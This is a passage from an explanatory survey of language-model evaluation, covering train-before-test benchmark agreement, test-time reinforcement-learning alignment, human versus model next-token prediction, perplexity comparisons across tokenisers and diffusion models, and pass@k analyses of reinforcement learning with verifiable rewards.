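The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 under train-before-test, with increases for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The 61 models form 1,830 model pairs. Ignoring ties, two typical benchmarks disagreed on the order of about 440 model pairs under direct evaluation and about 220 after fine-tuning.

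Some of the largest changes were in benchmarks that had looked like outliers. Natural Questions Open, unlike most of the other benchmarks, requires an answer in the model's own words. Its average agreement with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74 after fine-tuning. GSM8K and MathQA both contain maths word problems, but GSM8K requires a worked answer and MathQA is multiple choice. Their τ rose from only 0.55 under direct evaluation to 0.84 after fine-tuning.

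Random error is not the main cause of the original disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues counted two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, average agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

The improvement is much smaller among models of similar size. For those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still rank about 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. For those with 9 to 10 billion, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. The families show the same pattern. τ rose from 0.25 to 0.88 for Pythia's eight models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but only from 0.25 to 0.30 for the Yi models, which all had similar amounts of pretraining compute.

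Zhang and colleagues expected this, since the models differ mainly in compute and grouping them by size removes most of that difference. But a buyer whose hardware limits them to models of about 8 billion parameters learns much less from a single benchmark than the headline τ of 0.76 implies.

### Perplexity and the single component

Every base model in the study has log loss on ordinary text as its main proxy objective, but under direct evaluation the models' perplexity rankings agree only weakly with their benchmark rankings. Zhang and colleagues measured log loss per byte on Wikipedia articles, arXiv abstracts and Stack Exchange questions from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining. The average τ between the log loss rankings and the benchmark rankings was 0.48 under direct evaluation and 0.74 after the models were fine-tuned for each text collection and each benchmark.

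This part of the comparison excludes the Gemma models because the testing software mismeasured them. The software cuts long texts into windows and omits the start marker that Gemma needs. Without the marker, a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters scored more than four times worse on Wikipedia text than a Pythia model with 410 million.

Perplexity measured *before* fine-tuning also predicted benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78 for base models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone did not produce the later agreement, because the perplexities came from models that had not yet been fine-tuned for the comparison. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text, so the perplexity of these models no longer indicates much about their potential.

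Zhang and colleagues then looked for structure in the whole table of scores with *principal component analysis*. The first component is the best approximation of the form

score of model j on benchmark i ≈ mᵢ + wᵢgⱼ

where mᵢ is the benchmark's average, gⱼ is a single number for each model, and wᵢ describes how strongly the benchmark responds to it. Under direct evaluation, this approximation accounted for 70% of the variance between scores. Under train-before-test it accounted for 86%, and for the Qwen models alone, 93%.

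We should expect this result from the sum S = G + F + ε if g measures general ability and fine-tuning has evened out F, which varies from one benchmark to the next. Single-number capability indices rely on the same kind of structure. But g also rises with pretraining compute, and the largest model here has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. A range that wide would produce a dominant component even if models of equal size had quite different strengths. For the Yi models, which were trained with similar amounts of compute, the figure is only 67% after fine-tuning.

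### Test-time alignment

Train-before-test needs a training set, and many current benchmarks have none. AIME, an American maths competition that developers often use to test reasoning, has only 30 questions a year. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a way to prepare models with the test questions themselves and almost no answers. It has two stages:

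1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer. It writes many responses, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct ones. This mainly teaches it the expected format.
2. The model then practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and training rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer.

On GSM8K and MathQA, the method raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.58 to 0.91. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar effect with ordinary fine-tuning.

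Wang and Heckel used this method to re-examine models trained to reason. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with variants that other teams had fine-tuned on maths, mostly by reinforcement learning. In published results, the variants led the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the two stages, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the variants. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may come from familiarity with the task. Earlier work that let models attempt each problem many times had raised a similar doubt.

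DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on solutions written by a much stronger model (*distillation*), which Wang and Heckel suggest can bring lasting improvements in reasoning beyond alignment with the task. The exception also makes the main result more believable, because it shows that the procedure does not equalise every model it is applied to.

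The 27-point figure is less reliable than the scores after alignment, because Wang and Heckel took the "before" scores from other papers but measured the "after" scores themselves. Prompts and other settings may therefore differ between the two. Their results for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, suggest that such differences matter. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, the published scores were 0.6% for a base version given extra maths data and 50.0% for a variant trained further by reinforcement learning. After alignment, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The gap narrowed mostly because the base version's score rose, and its original 0.6% must largely reflect unusable output. But the reinforcement-learning variant also lost almost four points, which extra familiarity with the test should not have caused.

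The second stage can also raise a score without teaching the model to solve any new problem. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 40% of its responses and gives no wrong answer as often. It answers another question correctly in 20% of its responses but gives one particular wrong answer in 35%. Its average accuracy is 30%. If training continues until the model always gives its most common answer to each question, it will always get the first right and the second wrong, for an average of 50%. This gain in reliability matters a great deal to someone who asks a question only once.

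Because the majority answer is a proxy for the correct one, the preparation can itself cause over-optimisation. Wang and Heckel observed this on a clinical benchmark of diagnosis from patient records. When they skipped the first stage, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, which made the majority unanimous and left accuracy at 25%.

The clinical benchmark shows how much direct evaluation can understate a model's ability. The benchmark has no training set, and doctors would have to label cases to create one. After both stages, Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and the score of MedGemma, a version of Gemma built for medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen models reached about the level of the human doctors in an earlier study.

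Training on test questions, even without answers, would normally be considered bad practice. Wang and Heckel checked for harm by training models on half of MATH500 and testing them on both halves. Scores on the unseen half were only slightly lower. The method does not suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs may look completely different, so a majority vote has little meaning.

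### Did training reveal ability or create it?

All of these experiments compare models after further training, and equal scores are taken as a sign that the earlier gap was not one of underlying ability. But the newer models may really have been better before that training, and the older ones may just have learned quickly. Similarly, a person who speaks Italian has an ability that another person lacks, even if the other could learn it with a year of lessons.

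This objection is strong for GSM8K. The fine-tuning data contained 200 million tokens of maths problems with worked solutions, enough to teach a model a good deal of arithmetic reasoning. An older model that caught up may therefore have learned the ability that GSM8K is supposed to measure. If so, the experiment shows that the gap took little training to close, but the newer models were still better at school maths when they were released.

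On MMLU, by contrast, the newer models' lead seems to have come mostly from practice with the format. Wang and Heckel point out that MMLU's practice questions largely test reading comprehension, while the test covers knowledge of many subjects. A model is unlikely to learn much law or medicine from the practice questions. The cloze results are even stronger evidence, because the gap closed there without any training.

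Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried to separate the two explanations statistically. They split the newer models' lead into a part explained by training on the test task and a direct part that includes everything else. On MMLU, training on the test task accounted for 7.1 points, and the direct part was −0.4, with a standard error of 0.9. On GSM8K, the direct part was 0.0, but its standard error was 3.2, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of about six points for either the newer or the older models.

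Their calculation assumes that practice *saturates*, meaning that beyond some amount, more practice makes no difference. Otherwise, a model that started with more practice would stay ahead after identical fine-tuning. Suppose that n practice examples raise a model's score by 10(1 − e^(−n/10,000)) points, and that one model has already seen 20,000 examples and another none. The first starts 8.6 points ahead. If both then train on 10,000 more, it still leads by 3.2 points, but after 100,000 more the lead is negligible. The older models did catch up, which suggests that the real fine-tuning sets were large enough.

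### What counts as the same preparation

Even if every model gets the same data, someone has to choose that data, and the choice can change a model's accuracy. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the collection. Under their own method, it varied by less than 1% when they changed the single practice question. This comparison favours their method somewhat, because its second stage used nearly the same questions every time, while the fine-tuning data changed completely.

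A swing of that size in one model's score does not necessarily change a ranking. If a poor collection lowers every model's score by 16 points, their order stays the same. But the order can change if the collection suits some models better than others, for instance because its solutions resemble text that one developer had already used. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the ranking with a second collection. The ARC and HellaSwag results are reassuring here, since both gaps closed after fine-tuning on questions from other tests.

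Identical training settings can also be unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their standard learning rate, which controls the size of each correction during training, lowered the accuracy of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so they used a tenth of that rate for those models. To check that their settings did not favour older models, they repeated the MMLU experiment and gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates. The estimated gap moved from half a point in favour of older models to half a point in favour of newer ones.

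Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for every model and kept the one that performed best on a separate validation set. They chose their benchmarks from 37 candidates with enough training data. They dropped seven that required long written answers, which are slow to evaluate and too hard for small models. They dropped another five because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them with fine-tuning. Most of those models had fewer than 500 million parameters, so the benchmarks may have been too hard for them. Still, leaving out benchmarks on which fine-tuning failed probably makes train-before-test look more consistent than it would be in general use.

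Another exclusion, a test called PAWS, had the reverse effect. Under direct evaluation, its ranking ran opposite to almost all the others, apparently because of an unusual prompt, so keeping it would have made direct evaluation look even less consistent.

It is also unclear how far the ranking results extend to today's leading systems. The 61 models all date from before 2025, and Zhang and colleagues limited them to 14 billion parameters to save computation. The benchmarks mostly ask for a short answer or a choice between options. The method could still suit large models that carry out long tasks, but the τ of 0.76 might not carry over.

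The extra computation is a lesser problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 processors for fine-tuning, compared with about 400 for evaluation. In a test with one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that ordinary train-before-test took 32 times as long as direct evaluation, and their own method 6.6 times. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators can compensate by running fewer benchmarks once rankings carry over from one benchmark to another. This works best when the models differ widely in size.

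### Models as people use them

Most people never fine-tune a model, and Zhang and colleagues say direct evaluation remains useful for judging whether a model is ready for deployment. They recommend train-before-test for people who intend to develop a model further, such as a team choosing a base model to adapt or a checkpoint to continue training.

A team like that might prefer to evaluate models directly on the benchmark closest to its application. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, for three reasons. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same skill rank models differently under direct evaluation. No benchmark matches an application exactly, so the team still has to generalise. And teams often adapt their models before use, which can change how the models rank.

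Many commercial providers do not readily allow fine-tuning of their models. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fault of the providers and hope that train-before-test will give them a reason to change. They also ask the creators of new benchmarks to publish training data alongside the test. For now, an evaluator who wants to include closed models can put a few solved examples in the prompt. With five examples, average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. Solved examples are a weak substitute in the comparison of newer and older models too, where every model had five in its prompt from the start and the newer ones still led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

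## A study with human participants: people against language models at next-word prediction

An evaluator can fine-tune 61 language models on the same data, but not a person. People have also never trained to predict tokens, which is all that a base model has trained to do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) deliberately compared the two at this task. They point out that tests such as question answering are an unfair way to compare models with people, because base models are trained on a different objective. Their own comparison favors the models instead, since only the models had trained on the metric. It used passages from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages.

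### Guessing the next token

In the first experiment, 60 participants read a passage on a website and guessed the single most likely next token. After each guess, the site showed the correct token and moved on to the next one. The participants were either connected to the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, scored higher than every participant.

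Memorising web pages probably doesn't explain the models' lead. GPT-Neo-1.3B had almost the same accuracy on text from its training set (54.5%) as on held-out text (54.7%). Shlegeris and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a podcast transcript, in which the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

### Inferring a probability from pairs of tokens

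Accuracy doesn't measure how much probability a person or model gives to the tokens they didn't pick, so the second experiment estimated human perplexity. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a person who assigned a probability to one of them every second would need about 14 hours to predict a single token.

Collecting one guess each from many people is not a good substitute. Oh and Linzen (2026) note in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that distinguishing the probabilities of two unlikely words this way would take many millions of participants. Any token that nobody guessed would also get a probability of zero and make the perplexity infinite.

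Shlegeris and colleagues instead asked 54 participants to compare two tokens at a time:

1. The participant reads up to 120 tokens of text and sees two candidates for the next one. One is the real token, y, and the other, x, comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters.
2. The participant states the probability p that x is the real token, choosing from 11 values between 1% and 99%. The ratio r(x) = p/(1 − p) then measures how likely the participant finds x compared with y.
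3. The researchers combine the ratios for different x into h(y), the probability that people give to the real token.
4. They average −ln h(y) over the passages and take the exponential, which gives the perplexity.

The third step works because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x)

where the sum includes y itself, with a ratio of 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and a participant found the real one twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. The ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the real token has a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%.

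With the full vocabulary, the sum would need 50,000 ratios for each prediction. *Importance sampling* estimates the sum from a few of them. If GPT-2 small draws x with probability g(x), the average of r(x)/g(x) over many draws approaches the full sum, because dividing by g(x) cancels the effect of drawing some tokens more often. In the small example, suppose GPT-2 small gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The values of r/g are then 2, 1.67 and 1.25, and their average, weighted by how often each token is drawn, is again 1.75. Drawing tokens uniformly would also give the right average, but almost every question would concern a token that nobody considers possible.

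Drawing x from a language model creates another difficulty. A participant who believed that GPT-2 imitated web text perfectly could not tell the real token from the generated one, and should always answer 50%. The researchers therefore awarded g(x) ln p points when x was the real token and g(y) ln(1 − p) when y was. For a given pair, the chance that x is the real token is proportional to h(x)g(y), and the chance that y is real is proportional to h(y)g(x). The expected score is therefore proportional to

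g(x)g(y) · [h(x) ln p + h(y) ln(1 − p)]

which is highest when p = h(x)/[h(x) + h(y)], whatever the participant thinks of GPT-2. This is a proper scoring rule adapted to the way the researchers chose the candidates.

Shlegeris and colleagues concluded from 1,640 comparisons that people have a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. They tested other language models with the same procedure, including a version that rounded each model's answers to the 11 permitted values. With only about ten draws per passage, the procedure tends to make any predictor look better than it is. In a check on two models, this error was at most 0.5 bits per token with about 40 draws, and the gap between people and models was much larger. The procedure also assumes that all participants share one probability distribution. The researchers claim only reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, not a precise figure.

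### Reasons the human scores may be too low

The participants had not studied how GPT-2 divides text into tokens, although the website only let them enter valid tokens. The gap in accuracy was considerably smaller on tokens that formed whole words, which made up 62% of the total. Part of that change may come from the filter also removing many rare names whose frequency the models estimate well. In the perplexity experiment, keeping only whole words did not change the conclusion.

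Perplexity also penalises people for being bad at stating probabilities, even if they are good at predicting text. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand. Rounding answers to five values made the models' scores much worse but barely affected the people's, which suggests that the participants were not making fine distinctions. Motivation may also have mattered, since participants received an hourly wage or a flat $15 regardless of how well they predicted.

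The second experiment was also small, with only 120 tokens to predict. In the first version of their paper, Shlegeris and colleagues wrote that people were worse than even a two-layer model at judging pairs of tokens. In the revised version, they compare people with GPT-2 small instead, and acknowledge that some people might beat it, or even GPT-Neo-1.3B, with enough practice.

### Shannon's guessing game

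People seem to score better in an older experiment. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess a text letter by letter from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The person guessed each letter until it was right, and could consult tables of letter frequencies and a dictionary. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

Shannon wanted to measure the *entropy* of English, the average number of bits per letter that a perfect predictor would need. He noted that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text, because an identical twin who made the same guesses could use the list to reconstruct it. If qᵢ is the share of letters guessed correctly on attempt i, the entropy is therefore at most

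−Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

With a corresponding lower bound, he put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter at 100 letters of context.

The people in Shannon's game only ranked the possible next letters. Shannon then calculated the probabilities from how often their first guess, second guess and so on were right, so overconfidence could not hurt their score. Shlegeris and colleagues did not correct their participants' answers in this way, so overconfidence could hurt those scores. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes Shannon's game, which asks for the best prediction, from language modelling, which asks for a probability estimate.

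At 4.5 characters per token, Shannon's range corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 6.5 to 58. GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-Neo-1.3B scored about 29 and 18 on held-out text in Shlegeris and colleagues' tests. Both values fall within that range, so Shannon's result does not establish whether his subjects were better or worse than these models. The conversion is also rough, because his text had no punctuation and did not distinguish upper and lower case.

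A recent repeat of the game came closer to a direct comparison. Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, recruited 184 volunteers to guess sentences from Ukrainian news articles. They also scored language models on the same sentences, which were newer than the models' training data. Gemma 3 base models ranged from 0.98 bits per character (1 billion parameters) to 0.72 (27 billion). The human upper bound depends heavily on how many of the worst sessions the researchers leave out.

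| Worst sessions left out | Human upper bound (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.38 |
| 65% | 1.20 |
| 80% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

Lavreniuk and colleagues chose a cutoff of 65%, at which the people score below every Gemma model. At 80% they would beat the smallest model, and at 90% they would beat all of them. The table shows that measured human performance depends on the cutoff. But its last rows are poor evidence of human ability, because selecting sessions by score keeps lucky guessers as well as skilled ones, and some volunteers reported that they could look the sentences up online. The conditions also differed, because the volunteers saw text entirely in capitals without punctuation, while the models saw normal capitalization and punctuation.

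### Whether practice would make the comparison fair

People call a Go program superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years. Nobody has trained people to predict tokens for that long, or selected the most talented. Seven of Shlegeris and colleagues' participants made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was still between 26% and 32%. This rules out a quick improvement, though people might still improve slowly with more practice. The researchers think it very unlikely that even the best people could beat much larger models, but they could not test this.

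For someone who needs text predicted today, perhaps to compress it, the model is the better choice, even if people could improve with practice. Practice would matter for comparing potential performance, because people are unused to tokens and to stating probabilities, and practice would remove these handicaps, which are unrelated to their knowledge of language. But it could not give people as much experience of language as a model gets. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. An evaluator could instead train a model on 100 million words, but this would test how efficiently the model learns.

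Oh and Linzen report that today's models predict words much better than people do, and attribute this to the models' training data and memory. Someone who has never learned where Elvis Presley was born cannot predict "Tupelo", however well they follow the sentence. Better prediction has also stopped making models more like human readers. In older studies, the models that predicted text best also best explained how long people spend on each word, but from around 2022, better predictors explained these reading times less well.

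### Prediction and understanding

People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did, even though GPT-2 was better at predicting tokens. A writer needs only one good continuation to stay coherent, but a low perplexity requires good probability estimates for every plausible continuation. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a model has to learn everything that helps it guess the next token, including habits of wording that do not affect whether a text makes sense.

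This can decide the ranking. Suppose that 5 tokens in a passage of 100 depend on following the argument, and a person's loss on each is 3 bits lower than a model's. The other 95 depend on phrasing and spelling, and the model's loss on each is half a bit lower. The person is 15 bits ahead on the first group and 47.5 bits behind on the second, so the model scores better overall even though the person followed the argument better.

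In 2022, people did better against language models on tests that focus on meaning or reasoning. Some people still beat the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict a word that depends on broad context, OpenAI put perplexity at 1 to 2 for people and 3 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues suspect that the human figure was an educated guess.

People have since largely lost their advantage on such tests. Leading models now solve nearly all of MATH, and even the small Llama variant that Wang and Heckel aligned solved almost half of a selection from it. Models have also become very good at using distant context. Oh and Linzen report that models give repeated passages probabilities close to 1, while people predict the repeated words less accurately. Models are less likely than people to accept an ungrammatical sentence such as "The keys on the table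 is rusty".

### Chat-tuned models

A chat-tuned model is at a similar disadvantage to the human participants when it is scored by perplexity on general text, because its latest training had a different objective. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than the base model's. For OLMo 7B, preference training with DPO raised perplexity by nearly 3 points.

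The same comparison found 26 kinds of text that one of the two Llama models predicted clearly better than the other. The chat model was better on 17 of them, including many features of narrative style and web markup, while the base model was better on source attributions and archival formatting. Average perplexity doesn't show these differences, and it is also a poor way to choose a chatbot because users want good replies. Fine-tuning both models on the same text first would make their preparation more equal, but could undo some of the chat training.

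### Models with different tokenisers

A model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, which tends to raise its perplexity. The usual correction is *bits per byte*, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) defines as

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (average log loss per token / ln 2)

Suppose a text is 1,000 bytes long. Model A splits it into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, or 4 bits per token. Model B splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 24, or 4.58 bits per token. The whole text takes 1,000 bits with A and 917 with B, or 1.00 and 0.92 bits per byte, so B is better despite its higher perplexity.

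*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) calls it a myth that bits per byte is independent of the tokeniser, though many papers describe it that way. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that perplexity per word reduces tokeniser bias without eliminating it. One reason is that a model can usually produce the same string through several token sequences. The standard calculation counts only one, so it understates the string's probability by an amount that varies between models. Another is that a context window of 1,024 tokens covers more text for a model with longer tokens.

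Even when models are measured in the same units, the amount of context can change how they compare. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss per character of four models with different tokenisers. With more than 1,000 characters of context, three of the four had almost identical losses, but with fewer than 100 the models differed considerably.

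### Diffusion models and bounds on likelihood

Some language models do not predict text from left to right, so their perplexity is harder to calculate. A *masked diffusion* model starts from a text with every token hidden and reveals the tokens over several steps. The exact probability of a text would have to include every route by which the model could have revealed it, which is usually too much to compute. Developers therefore report a lower bound on the log probability. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives it as

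L(x) = E[ (1/t) · ln p(x | z) ]

where z is the text after hiding each token with probability t, and the average runs over values of t between 0 and 1. The model scores well if it can fill in the gaps at every level of masking.

Since L(x) is never higher than the true log probability, the perplexity calculated from it is never lower than the true perplexity. Suppose a left-to-right model has an exact perplexity of 20. A diffusion model with a reported bound of 18 has a lower perplexity, because its true value is 18 or less. If the bound is 24, we can't tell which model has the lower perplexity, because the diffusion model's true value could be 19. Ranking two diffusion models by bounds of 22 and 24 could also put them in the wrong order, since, as *Generative Frontiers* (2026) explains, the gap between the bound and the true value differs between models and is generally too hard to compute.

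The bound may also favour models trained on it. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares a new model, trained on a different objective, with Duo, a diffusion model trained directly on the bound. The new model had a slightly worse bound but was no worse at generating text from a prompt. Its true likelihood may have been just as good, but the experiment could not measure it.

*TUBE* (2026) adds a bound from the other side, so the true likelihood must lie within an interval. An evaluator can then rank a diffusion model against a left-to-right model whenever the left-to-right model's exact score falls outside that interval. *DUEL* (2026) proposes an exact likelihood for masked diffusion models. Its main comparison uses models with 110 million parameters that differ only in their training objective. It also scores LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, and Llama 3 8B, but does not calculate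 a gap between them because their data and training compute differ.

*Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) asks researchers to state whether a reported value is exact or a bound, which tokeniser and unit it uses, and whether both kinds of model had the same preprocessing and context length. Even an exact likelihood would not measure the quality of a model's text. *Generative Frontiers* treats likelihood as a useful indicator of how well larger models could perform after fine-tuning.

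## Repeated-sampling experiments: one answer or many

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The number of attempts an evaluator allows can therefore change which model ranks first, and it also affects whether the comparison is fair. Reinforcement learning usually rewards each answer separately, so the proxy objective of a model trained this way matches a metric based on single answers but not one that allows many attempts.

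### Pass@k and its estimator

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, pass@k is the average over all problems of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

Suppose a tuned model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. A base model has a 0.3 chance per attempt of solving each problem in 90% of the set, and never solves the other 10%.

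| Attempts | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 2 | 60% | 46% |
| 3 | 60% | 59% |
| 4 | 60% | 68% |
| 16 | 60% | 90% |

The tuned model has more than twice the base model's score at one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at four.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate pass@k from samples. The standard method draws n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

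1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. If one of four answers is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the first formula would give only 0.44. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the estimator, shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so the shortcut would also favour whichever model the evaluator had sampled more often.

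### Reinforcement learning against the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar reversal in real models. They studied *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the model only if that answer is correct. They asked whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

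In maths, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that another team had trained by RLVR. They used six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and drew between 128 and 1,024 answers to each problem. Both versions of a model received the same prompt, without solved examples. The trained versions led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. They saw the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with images.

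They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows the progress of one run with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
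| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@256 ended below its starting level on both tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find correct answers more efficiently but does not give it new reasoning abilities, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. On AIME 2024, for example, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The trained model's answers also had low perplexity under the base model, which suggests the base model could easily have produced them, although this check covered only two problems.

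The crossing is less regular in their own results than this conclusion implies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RLVR algorithms, and all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 on MATH500. Three were also ahead on the Omni-MATH test, by less than a point.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled by training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. In Wang and Heckel's comparison, a distilled model was also the only one to keep its lead after equal preparation.

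### Lucky guesses

Pass@k gives full credit if any one of k attempts is correct, however the model arrived at the answer. On a question with ten possible answers, a blind guess is right 10% of the time, but at least one of sixteen guesses is right 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from a set of probability problems whose correct answers take only 30 different values. The base model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts per problem, but blind guessing among the 30 values would solve almost 99% of them with 128 attempts per problem.

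They propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. When there are ten possible answers, a threshold of 0.2 excludes problems solved only by blind guessing. In the invented example, the base model scores 90% at that threshold and the tuned model scores 60%, but at 0.5 the base model scores zero and the tuned model still scores 60%.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of maths problem and tested it on variants outside the training range. Before training, the model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After training with GRPO, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. Training with GSPO, a related algorithm, gave 20.3% and 15.4%, so which algorithm is better depends on how reliable the user needs the model to be.

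Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 GSM8K questions that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. For equally hard AIME questions, they found one for five of the six they could judge. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, which is stronger evidence against guessing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

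### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overrates base models because they often reach the right answer through wrong or incomplete reasoning. Their variant, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning (the "chain of thought") and the final answer are both correct. The estimator is the same, except that c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If 4 of 100 attempts give the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, pass@50 is 94% and CoT-Pass@50 is 50%.

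Checking so many solutions by hand would be impractical, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge. It checked each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, a majority, or all of the checks were favourable. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model kept a clear lead up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made little difference on two easier benchmarks and brought no improvement on Minerva.

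They also offer a theoretical reason for the improvement. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time, and half of a model's attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.6. GRPO reinforces attempts that score above average, so it favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The argument fails on problems where a faulty shortcut reliably gives the right answer.

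The two hand checks are hard to reconcile. Yue and colleagues found sound solutions from the base model for most of the hard problems they read, whereas Wen and colleagues found that the base model frequently reached correct answers by flawed reasoning. The two groups examined different models, and each read only a small number of solutions. The automatic judge covers far more solutions, but it may be biased toward the style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces, because its developers trained it on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes and that they tested few trained models.

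### Longer or different training

Yue and colleagues' GRPO run lasted 450 steps. ProRL, a 2025 method from Liu, Diao and colleagues, trains for much longer. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers found new patterns of reasoning and suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of problem and stopped too soon. They also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

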